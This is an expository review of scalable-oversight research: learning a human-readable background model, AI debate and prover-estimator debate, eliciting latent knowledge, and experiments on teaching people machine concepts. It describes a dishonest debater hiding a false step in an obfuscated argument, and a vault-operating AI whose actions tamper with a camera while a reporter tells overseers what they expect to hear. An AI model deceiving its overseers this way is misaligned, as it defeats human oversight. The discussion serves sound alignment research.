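Christiano originally proposed to handle the size of z by keeping it as text without ever writing all of it down. If z is trillions of words long, a model he calls Mz could output the ith word when given the number i. He doubted this simple version would work, because it makes the model's task too hard. To produce word number 4,000,000,017, for instance, the model would have to work out which sentence the word belongs to and what the rest of that sentence is.

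He was more optimistic about a tree of descriptions, which relates each complex object in z to slightly simpler ones, and those to simpler ones still, until a person can read the result directly. The top of the tree might summarize everything z covers in ten parts. One part might be about animals, with ten parts of its own, and a reader who kept choosing would eventually reach the coats of wolf-like dogs. Twelve choices among ten parts can reach any of a trillion endpoints, and the model only has to expand one description at each step.

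A person would rely on amplification or debate to choose where to look in the background model, z. Irving added that people would also need to ask what the words in a passage mean, since whether a husky is "fluffy" depends on what the term means in z.

As with shorter texts, the search would adjust a numerical code instead of the words, and the code would determine which text Mz produces. Christiano would train Mz to imitate how people with AI assistants come up with hypotheses, which he regarded as an open problem in machine learning. Nobody could read the final code, and the readable text would exist only as Mz's answers to requests.

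Barnes's main argument for having such a z concerns knowledge that a network gains by practice. Suppose two debaters disagree about how to approach a physics problem. One prefers conservation of energy and the other prefers adding up the forces, and each can only say that their method has worked better on past problems. They could debate this by splitting D, the record of past problems, in half. One would state how well their method did on each half, and the other would challenge one of the figures. With a billion examples, about 30 rounds of this would bring them to a single example that a judge could check.

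But as Barnes explained to Filan, the debaters wouldn't know these figures, because an efficient network keeps the rule of thumb but not the details of how well it did on each example. They would have to test the rule against D every time, whereas a rule in z has already passed that test.

Barnes describes the search as a single pass over the data, which slightly understates the work because the search has to score many candidates. If it scored 1,000 of them on all of D, it would need as many passes as 1,000 debates that each went through D once. The search would need fewer passes than debate only if people asked more than 1,000 such questions, which is likely for any system in wide use.

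### Whether the assistants bring the problem back

A commenter on Christiano's post, jon_crescent, saw a problem with any z that people can't read unaided. The assistants that help people read it are also networks. If they were trained on D and then helped with questions from D*, the scheme would again depend on how networks generalize from one to the other. An assistant that had only looked up passages for photographs of dogs on snow might look up the wrong ones for a dog on grass.

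Christiano replied that developers should also train the assistants on questions from D*, as they should the network that predicts people's answers. He also considered the danger that some part of z might be used only on D*, without anyone having examined it in training. An assistant that judges the plausibility of z is rewarded for showing that z is needlessly complicated. This reward encourages it to examine any part that doesn't help with D, so every part should come up somewhere in training.

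The commenter then asked why people needed z if assistants trained on D* could consult D. Christiano answered that the assistants would still have to decide what to do with D and learn at least as much from it as an ordinary network does. The commenter agreed that z had a clear advantage if it was much smaller than D, because the data would then have to be condensed only once.

By the time of this exchange, Christiano had become less optimistic about the immense text. He thought z would have to reflect the structure of the original network, instead of being the output of a second model that reproduces everything the first has learned. He wanted to start with the case in which people have plenty of time to study a z as large as the weights, and expected that it would be straightforward to extend this to people with limited time. He mainly worried that finding such a z seemed really hard and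 might just be the original problem in another form. Irving also thought z would likely end up being the network's weights, with statements produced only when someone asks for them. Both views imply something like Barnes's annotated network.

### Obfuscated arguments

Christiano seems to have changed his mind partly because Barnes and others had found a weakness in debate. Barnes had been running debates between people who knew a lot of physics, with judges from the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk who knew little. One question was what happens to the water level when icebergs with various things inside them melt.

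Changing the rules could solve some of the problems that came up. For example, judges often couldn't tell which of two alleged mistakes was real. The new rules let a debater give up a few points to choose which one to pursue. Following a real mistake eventually leads to something obviously wrong, so an honest debater wins back more than the points they gave up.

Obfuscated arguments defeated this rule too. The honest debater knows that one of the opponent's claims about physics must be false, but can't tell which. If the dishonest debater splits the argument into ten parts, and keeps splitting each part into ten for six levels in total, there are a million small claims. If only one is false, an honest debater who guesses at each level has a one in a million chance of reaching it.

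Barnes told Filan that the experiments had not firmly established the problem. The group had constructed some of these arguments and judged that a practised debater could produce more, but Barnes didn't think this should necessarily convince others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more confident, and say that obfuscation emerged naturally in Barnes's work. The earlier example of a large number falsely claimed to be prime shows that obfuscation is possible in principle.

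An immense z would give a dishonest debater many opportunities to do this. A debate about what z implies could cover thousands of passages, with one small misreading somewhere among them. One earlier protocol avoids the problem by making the debater write out the complete argument in a form people can check. But that gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that people only have to look at a small part of the argument.

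### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

In prover-estimator debate, a prover splits a claim into parts and an estimator assigns a probability to each. This gives the prover little reward for obfuscation. Suppose exactly one of q parts is false, neither side can tell which, and the estimator gives each part a 1/q probability of being false. The part the prover disputes is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 1/q. If the prover repeats this at the next level, the error shrinks to 1/q². The prover's reward is proportional to the error, which with ten parts is 0.1 at the first level and 0.01 at the second.

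The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues limits what the prover can earn. Let d be the number of levels and ρ the stability of the argument, where a larger ρ means that small errors in the parts have a larger effect on the conclusion. An honest prover with a stable argument, who knows the answer to every part, can earn an average of at least

1/ρ^(d+1)

on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. Against a suitable estimator, no prover can average more than

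p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where p is the probability that the prover's answers are correct, and η is an error that the estimator can reduce by computing more. A prover that earns close to the first amount must therefore be right nearly all the time. If its earnings stay well below that, developers know that training hasn't worked.

The value of 1/ρ^(d+1) shrinks quickly as the number of levels d grows, and η has to be smaller still. In the drug studies example, where ρ was 4, the honest prover's guaranteed earnings with five levels are 1/4,096. To guarantee correct answers 95% of the time, η has to be about a hundredth of that. The bound on the estimator's computation grows as 1/η², which is about 170 billion here, before counting the other factors. For a tree with twelve levels, like the one that reached a trillion endpoints, 1/η² would be about 270 million times larger. The proof gives only an upper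 bound, and a trained system might need far less computation, but the guarantee is of little practical use for a z of that size.

Prover-estimator debate also excludes the rules of thumb that worried Barnes, because it requires the prover to know the answer to every part. The claim that a method worked on most of a billion examples is quite stable, since a few errors in the record wouldn't change the conclusion. But the prover no longer has the record, so it can't answer questions about the parts. The debate might help people read z, but it doesn't replace the search that checks z against D.

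### Debates about a text the judge has not read

The experiments closest to reading z through debate use short stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about research up to 2024, describes several of them. A judge must answer a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it. Two debaters who have read the story argue for different answers and can support them with verified quotations. For comparison, other judges hear from a single adviser, who argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

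In the first experiment, the debaters were people, including half of New York University's debate team. Judges were significantly more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Researchers then found the same advantage with language models as debaters. As the models got better at winning debates, the judges became more accurate. With a single adviser, stronger models made the judges less accurate, although the AI judge in that test believed the adviser about 90% of the time, which was far too often. A later study used a better-calibrated judge and a version of Meta's Llama fine-tuned for debate. Debate was again the only method that significantly improved the judge's accuracy as the debaters got stronger.

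Researchers at DeepMind, using a weaker language model as the judge, found no such benefit on questions that had no text to quote. This may be good news for learning the prior, since z would give the debaters a text to quote, but the tasks differed in other ways too. The stories are also more than a hundred million times shorter than a z of a trillion words. The judges only had to work out what a story said, whereas people using z would have to decide what it implies about a case it doesn't mention.

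*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can also disclose unwanted information while staying honest and following all the rules. A z that contained everything a network had learned from D might include private details and instructions for making weapons along with its descriptions of dogs, and either debater could show them to the judge just by quoting a relevant passage.

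## When the machine's concepts are not human concepts

A debate can lead people to the right passage of a background model, but the passage is useful only if it describes the world in terms they understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* considers what happens if the background model that predicts best describes the world in terms people don't understand.

### A diamond and a camera

The example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the building. Its predictor takes the start of a camera's video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out the one whose predicted video people would rate highest. Most sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video.

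A highly rated sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Developers therefore train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on cases where they are sure of the answer, such as videos in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They must then rely on the reporter in cases they can't judge.

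A Bayes net is a diagram of quantities, called nodes, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a probability for each of its values given the values of the nodes that point to it, and together these probabilities determine the probability of every combination of values. Christiano, Xu and Cotra assume for simplicity that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, but with different nodes. The predictor might have a node for what is at each point in space, while people have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

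Developers want the reporter to be a direct translator, which searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond and sets the human node to match. A human simulator instead takes the actions and the predicted video, and predicts what a person who saw them would believe. Both give the right answer to every training question. If people mislabel a few of those questions, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces their mistakes.

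Christiano, Xu and Cotra look for a training method that would work in the worst case. A "builder" proposes a method, and a "breaker" describes a situation in which it would fail. The situation only has to be possible, even if it is unlikely, so a counterexample shows that the method isn't guaranteed to work but gives little evidence of how often it would fail.

### Teaching people more

One proposal is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer then gives wrong answers in training. But another reporter could check for all 100 flaws, and in general draw the best conclusions that human concepts allow. It would match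 the operator's labels and still miss an attack that exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The next proposal is to extend what people know by having AI assistants, trained by a method such as debate or amplification, help them do science faster. Operators could then use the new discoveries to stage and label more sophisticated attacks. Christiano, Xu and Cotra assume that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope.

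In their counterexample, science needs more computation than gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent makes whatever changes improve the predictions, while science makes changes that people understand, and there is no particular reason why the two should need the same amount of computation. For instance, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation to train than a system that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The scheme has to be competitive, so developers can't use many times the computation of ordinary training to get explanations. The predictor would then contain knowledge that the assisted scientists lacked, and a reporter limited to the scientists' concepts would miss any tampering that depended on that knowledge. The authors concede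 that someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

### Adopting the best network of concepts

If gradient descent learns with fewer resources than science, people could adopt what it finds through imitative generalization. Here, imitative generalization searches for the best change to people's Bayes net. Nobody can write down a person's beliefs as a Bayes net, so in practice a change is information that leads people to predict differently, which is a background model, z.

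In the vault example, the ideal z would explain the flaw in the transistors without changing the meaning of "diamond" or "robber". People who accepted z would recognize the new attack and could label it for the reporter.

The counterexample is an ontology mismatch, in which the best Bayes net has no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". People could follow its rules and predict the camera image perfectly without knowing whether the diamond was still there. The net might also keep the familiar words but change their meaning. Suppose "the diamond is on the pedestal" came to mean that something on the pedestal will look like a diamond to the camera. People using this net would correctly predict the video of a convincing fake but wrongly answer that the diamond was safe. The authors consider this just as bad as losing the word, and worse if nobody notices.

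The scoring rule offers little protection against alien concepts. D consists of videos, so the sum depends on how well the net predicts videos, not on whether the diamond is really there. If a net with alien concepts predicted each of a million videos only 0.001 nats better than one with familiar concepts, it would gain 1,000 nats, enough to outweigh a plausibility advantage of 10^434 to 1 for the familiar net. And because a definition can't be false, a change of meaning might not even look implausible.

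This is the original problem again. People and their assistants have a model that makes excellent predictions, and they need to know what it implies about the diamond. They could label the cases they understand and train a reporter on those, but the reporter might again be a human simulator, this time simulating a person who uses the best net people can understand.

They nonetheless had some hope, because recognizing a correspondence may be much easier than discovering the model. They compared this to receiving the program that simulates our universe from the aliens who run it, along with the means to run it and watch ourselves on video. Working out the program's rules from scratch might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program to inspect, people might need only a few years to find which parts correspond to everyday objects, and the right answer might "click into place". Developers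 could then perhaps reward a reporter for using that correspondence. But the authors wanted to describe how people would recognize the right correspondence in any model they might receive, and had not yet found a way to do so.

They thought a predictor might represent only atoms where people see solid objects, but they considered such a clean mismatch unlikely and probably among the easier ones to translate. Another might forecast social trends from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worried most about messy mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognize parts of the computation as abstractions at all.

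A deep mismatch could also make training more likely to produce a human simulator, which may be simpler to learn because it doesn't have to translate the model's conclusions into words. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* notes that a model of a world with people in it already contains a lot of information about language, which an honest reporter could reuse. If the model represents people neuron by neuron, that information is much harder to extract, so the human simulator may still be simpler to learn.

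### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn a machine's concepts, because programs have played better than people for decades. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human play and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

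AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each position, the researchers took the line of play that the program preferred and compared it with clearly worse lines. Let a⁺(t) and a⁻(t) be the lists of numbers that represent the better and worse lines in one layer of the network after t moves. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, v, and found it by solving

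minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v · a⁺(t) ≥ v · a⁻(t) for every t.

The inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the better line as in the worse one throughout. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and minimizing it sets most weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. To find knowledge the program acquired late in training, the researchers used positions where two versions of it, 75 Elo rating points apart, preferred different moves.

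Many of the resulting vectors stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. For each v, they collected more positions that satisfied the same inequalities. They then chose a version that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of those positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples brought it to a level that would have required between 10,000 and 250,000 iterations of self-play to reach. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

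The remaining filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each v from the main patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's own games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it with less error, no matter how many patterns they used. That eliminated another 27.1%, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both filters. A concept that passes is absent from the patterns that human games produce inside AlphaZero, but a person may still have had the idea.

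All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or said which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

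| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because treating each concept as one observation gives at least 0.32 from their data. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin.

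A more serious weakness is that the grandmasters had no comparison group like the student programs that trained on random positions. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the grandmasters' gain came from the particular concepts and how much from learning that AlphaZero's moves tend to be strange. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible to it because they already look for unobvious ideas.

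In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move in front of Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened the king just enough that, several moves later, White could give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied the concept behind this puzzle went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

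The study is encouraging for learning the prior mainly because people can pick up an unfamiliar concept from examples even when nobody can put it into words. The researchers could only loosely describe what the positions had in common. A background model could therefore include examples as well as text, as Barnes suggested for dog breeds. But the researchers chose the concepts because they were teachable, and the students were the best in the world at their subject.

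The chess study also leaves out the hardest part of the SmartVault problem, because everyone agrees on what checkmate is and no new concept threatens to change its meaning. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* comes closer to that part. The researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although nothing in AlphaZero's training encouraged it to play or represent the game as people do. AlphaZero apparently added new concepts without discarding the human ones, which is what Christiano would want from a background model. But to find the human concepts, the researchers needed positions in which they already knew whether each concept was present, and people lack that knowledge in the SmartVault cases that matter.

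### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned concepts that had no names, which makes them hard to discuss or combine. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such concepts. Their example is a single network unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, which OpenAI called the "sentiment neuron" in 2017. The familiar word suggests that the unit measures what people mean by sentiment, and a new word would remind them that it may not. In the SmartVault, a new word would at least let people see that the meaning of "diamond" had changed.

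Hewitt and colleagues partly agree with the objection that a long enough description in ordinary words would do as well as a new word. But they point out that people could hardly communicate if they had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and that a short word can be used to form others, such as "houseboat". They expect superhuman systems to widen the gap between human and machine concepts, contrary to the objection that it will close by itself as models improve. AlphaZero doesn't fully support either view, since it had many human concepts and apparently some others too.

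The researchers' method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the list of numbers that represents that word, until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of response. In one test, they had Gemma, a small Google model, rate its own answers, and trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's standards. When they used the word to request extremely good answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they requested extremely "not good" answers. The difference is small, but the test showed that the answers Gemma rated lowest were often refusals. For example, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "not good".

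In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained new words for seven simple kinds of response, such as short, flattering or wrong answers, and asked a later version of Gemma to explain them. To check an explanation, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured how much of the effect remained. On average, the words produced 92% of the change in behaviour found in the training examples. Explanations that a stronger model had compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire produced 83%, and the best single-word synonyms produced 39%. So ordinary text could convey most of what the model had learned, at least for concepts that people already had.

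Some of the synonyms would mean nothing to a person. Gemma had learned a word for single-sentence answers and produced "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

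This is a small, harmless ontology mismatch of the silent kind, in which two models give a familiar word the same meaning but people don't. It also shows why the choice of reader matters. A person told to expect "a lack answer" would not predict a short one, so a z that relied on the word would score badly with people, but it could score well with a language model that was an unfaithful stand-in for them.

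One of the trained words had no human equivalent. It stood for responses that were more probable under a Gemini model than a reference response was. With the word in the prompt, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. A new word can therefore carry a machine's concept from one model to another. The experiments used only models as readers, so they did not test whether people could learn to use the word.

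### How much people and networks share

*Physics Steering* (2025) notes that language models often form internal features that closely resemble human concepts. This is not very surprising, because the models learn from human writing. Researchers have also shown that changing these features changes the models' behavior, so the resemblance is more than a coincidence. Networks trained on other kinds of data are a harder test.

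*Glyph* (2026) describes a system that looks for interpretable concepts in medical data, including features from Merlin, a model of medical scans. Its creators suspected that Merlin relied partly on concepts that radiologists don't routinely record in their reports. Radiologists looked at the scans that most activated one such concept and found severely distended, fluid-filled loops of bowel. They had no label for it in their reports but recognized it when they saw the scans. This is the sort of recognition that Christiano, Xu and Cotra hoped for, on a much smaller scale and in a case where people could see the relevant facts for themselves.

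A mismatch may also mean that people lack one concept, not that the whole framework is foreign. *Concept frustration* (2026) studies machine concepts that make familiar ones relate to each other in ways people would not expect. It reports that adding such a concept to the human list could remove the contradictions between the human and machine representations. A search for z could resolve a mismatch in the same way, by proposing an additional concept and keeping the old ones.

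The clearest evidence on the other side comes from experiments that *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites, in which Vafa and colleagues trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately but consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics, so they contained no concept of gravitational force to translate.

The experiment confirms that accurate predictions don't require human concepts, even where human concepts predict very well. But it is a weaker case than the counterexample in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, in which the best available model has no human concepts. Newton's laws predict orbits extremely well and people find them highly plausible, so a search that scored both fit and plausibility should rank them above whatever the networks learned. Ordinary training did not favor them in this way, so the result is more discouraging for Microscope AI,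 which tries to explain whatever network training produces, than for learning the prior.

### Scientific ideas taken from trained models

If people can understand some of what a network has learned, they should occasionally find something new in it. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* is a detailed example. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA and the chemical tags attached to it. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Earlier research had linked the disease to the chemical tags, so Goodfire expected the classifier to rely mainly on those.

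The classifier relied mostly on the lengths of the fragments. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to separate the model's activity into features, and found that nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. Cancer researchers already used fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically tried them for Alzheimer's.

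Goodfire then tested the idea without the network. It computed 2,478 simple measures of fragment length from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. It then tested a logistic regression using these 11 measures on a separate group of 25 people, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

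| Measures used | AUC on the separate group | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical tags | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is close to what Christiano wants from a background model. Researchers took a short, readable idea from a large network, and it still worked after a modest distribution shift. With only 25 people, however, the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be better than the other measures. Goodfire also warns that length might be predictive because of how the laboratories collected the samples, not because of the disease, which would make it a snow rule. Ontology was also not much of an obstacle here, because biologists already knew what fragment length was and needed the network only to identify it as worth examining.

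*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes similar cases in studies of dark matter haloes, the clumps of invisible matter in which galaxies form. Researchers trained networks to compress data about haloes into a few independent numbers, then measured how each number related to quantities physicists already used. One study used this method to find new connections between a halo's structure and its evolution. The method in effect partly translates the network's concepts, and it depends on having known quantities to translate them into.

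Sometimes the translation is easy. The same paper imagines a program that searches for formulas and, given data on gravity, returns

V(r) = −GMm/r + α/r³.

A physicist would recognize the first term as Newton's gravitational potential energy and could test whether the second was real. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating every mechanism found in a model this way, as a hypothesis about the world to test on new data and, where possible, without the model. That is good advice for science, but it can't replace the human prior, because the questions that matter in Christiano's problem are those whose answers people can't check.

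People can also learn from a machine without anyone extracting a concept from it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved, partly by abandoning traditional strategies, after DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the best of them. The players could test each new idea by playing it, but a person with a forecast for next year can't practise in a comparable way.

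*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives Donald Michie's 1988 standard for deciding whether a machine has taught people anything. Michie, a computer scientist, used "ultra-strong" for machine learning that conveys what it has learned to people in a form they can use. The test is whether the machine's explanation enables people to solve problems they could not solve before. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) measures this by having one group study only examples and another study the machine's explanation, then asking both new questions. The effect of the explanation is the difference between the groups' average scores.

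This is nearly the same as Christiano's measure of fit, which scores a background model by how well people predict once they have it. The paper concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing the most informative cases to ask about. Most of the scientific examples have not been tested this way. Goodfire, for instance, used its 11 measures in a formula and did not give them to doctors.

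## Experiments that build human priors into learning systems

Several experiments have given learning systems people's judgements about concepts, rather than teaching people a machine's concepts, and tested whether the systems then generalized better. Each experiment covers only some steps of learning the prior, and the one that covers the most steps is also the smallest.

### A prior fitted to people's answers

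*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) describes a model of how people learn a concept from a few examples. The model proposes hypotheses as English sentences, gives each one a prior probability and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Ellis fitted the prior to human judgements, which makes the model very close to Christiano's scheme.

One of the tasks was the Number Game, from a 1999 study. People see a few numbers between 1 and 100 that belong to a hidden concept, then rate how likely other numbers are to belong to it. Suppose the only example is 16. Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, reads the example and proposes descriptions such as "even numbers" and "powers of two". It also translates each description into a short program, and running the program on every number from 1 to 100 gives the concept's members. If a concept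 C has |C| members, the probability that it produces the example X is

p(X|C) = (1 − ε)/|C| + ε/100

when X is a member, and ε/100 when it isn't. The small number ε allows for stray examples. A concept with few members therefore gains more from each example it contains than a concept with many.

The table works through this for three hypotheses, with ε set to zero and priors made up for illustration.

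| Hypothesis | Members | Prior | Probability of producing 16 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 75% | 2% | 30% |
| Powers of two | 7 | 24.99% | 14.3% | 70% |
| 97 and 16 | 2 | 0.01% | 50% | 0.1% |

"97 and 16" fits best, because it has only two members and 16 is one of them. With equal priors it would get 75% of the posterior. It loses only because people find it so implausible, which is also why they would reject the snow rule.

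To predict whether another number belongs, the model adds up the posteriors of the hypotheses that contain it. The number 24 is even but not a power of two, so its probability is 30%. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, each one favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 7. Together they favour it by a factor of about 2,600, and the probability for 24 drops to 0.1%. People were less decisive. After those four examples, they were almost certain that powers of two belonged, but still thought that other even numbers such as 24 might. Ellis's full model has an adjustable setting, also fitted to people's ratings, that can soften the posterior in this way.

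Nobody in the experiment had to say how plausible a sentence was. A small language network turns each hypothesis C into a list of 384 numbers, φ(C), and the prior is proportional to

e^(θ·φ(C)),

where θ is a list of 384 weights. Ellis chose the weights that made the model's predictions match people's ratings as closely as possible. This avoids the difficulty of converting stated preferences into nats, because the prior comes from how people generalize. But it also means that θ can absorb anything else that improves the match, such as compensation for Codex's mistakes. And 384 weights that score one sentence are a long way from a prior over a library.

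With 50 to 100 proposed hypotheses, the fitted prior matched the eight participants' average ratings very closely. An earlier model of the same task had considered more than 5,000 hypotheses. When Ellis had the model state its hypotheses in Python code instead of English, the match was much worse, even with a fitted prior.

### Learning what "wudsy" means

Accuracy is hard to measure in the Number Game, because there is no right answer to whether 24 belongs with 16. Ellis therefore also used an experiment in which 1,596 people tried to learn 112 logical concepts. In each round, participants saw up to five shapes of different sizes and colours, picked the ones they thought were "wudsy", an invented word, and then saw the right answers. This task is closer to Christiano's setting, since the model has to predict a label for each case.

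The model with a fitted prior accounted for 81% of the variation in people's responses and came within 3% of their accuracy. It did better on both measures than GPT-4 alone, although GPT-4 is now a very old model. Fitting the prior mattered more here than in the Number Game. The alternative was the probability that a language model gives to each sentence, which depends heavily on wording. Ellis reports that the human prior made the model more accurate on average, as well as better at imitating people.

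That result directly supports the idea behind learning the prior, but it involves little distribution shift, because the test used the same 112 concepts as the fitting, with different examples and participants. Ellis also tested two new concepts, "shapes with the majority color" and "shapes with the least common color", on 16 new people. The model correctly predicted that people would learn the majority-color concept after two rounds. It predicted four rounds for the least-common-color concept, and people needed three.

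The experiment tests the scoring rule and the human prior together, with a weighted set of hypotheses instead of a single winner. Programs apply each hypothesis exactly, replacing the people who would use the winning hypotheses to label new cases. The experiment also leaves out the large dataset. Ellis was unsure whether the approach could scale to complex systems of rules.

The later searches by Feng and colleagues and by Zhang, Lian and Li also score a language model's proposals by how well they fit the data. But neither group fitted a prior to human data, as Ellis did, and that is the part of Ellis's model that most resembles Christiano's proposal.

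### Odd ones out

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in November 2025) describes a much larger experiment, which gave human judgements to image-recognition networks. It used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the one least like the others. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), a plain account that two of the researchers published the same month, includes the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people pick the starfish, but most of the networks pick the cat because they rely more on features such as texture and background colour, a fault much like the husky classifier's.

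Psychologists had already collected 4.7 million such choices from 12,340 people, but these covered only 1,854 pictures. When the researchers trained networks directly on the choices, the networks overfitted and, in almost every case, became worse at recognizing objects.

The researchers therefore extended the judgements in three steps. They took SigLIP-So400m, a strong network trained on pictures with captions, and left its weights alone. If x is the list of numbers with which it represents a picture, they learned a matrix W and a list b so that similarities between the adjusted lists,

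x′ = Wx + b,

matched people's choices. They also fitted the adjusted network, called the teacher, to estimates of how uncertain people were about each choice. Its agreement with people rose from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people's disagreements with one another limit any model to about 66.7%.

The researchers then drew ten million sets of three pictures from more than a million photographs in ImageNet. Each set had two pictures from one group that the teacher represented as similar, and one picture from another group. After the teacher judged the sets, the researchers trained other networks, called students, to reproduce its judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

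Lampinen and Greff attribute the failure of direct training to the small number of pictures, but that may not be the whole explanation. The students kept most of the benefit when the researchers cut the number of ImageNet photographs by a factor of up to 100. Choosing the sets of three at random, as the psychologists had done, gave consistently worse results than choosing them from the teacher's groups.

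The students' similarity judgements became much more like people's. On a new set of choices among very different things, agreement between people and ViT-B, a widely used type of network, rose from 36% to 68%. Before this training, ViT-B represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background, but afterwards it represented them as similar to other animals.

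Performance on ordinary recognition tasks improved too. In one test, each network had to learn new categories from one labelled picture per category. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and in one case, on pet breeds, it rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. In another test, a classifier was trained to recognize dogs from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, and tested on others, such as poodles. All the networks improved on all four versions. On natural photographs chosen because they fool classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

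### How much the human judgements contributed

The students might have improved only because they learned from a stronger network. To check this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure using the original SigLIP-So400m, which had not been adjusted to human choices, as the teacher. Most of the improvement in learning from a single picture remained. The human judgements added a small further gain, with higher accuracy in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset. This gain is statistically significant but much smaller than the headline results suggest.

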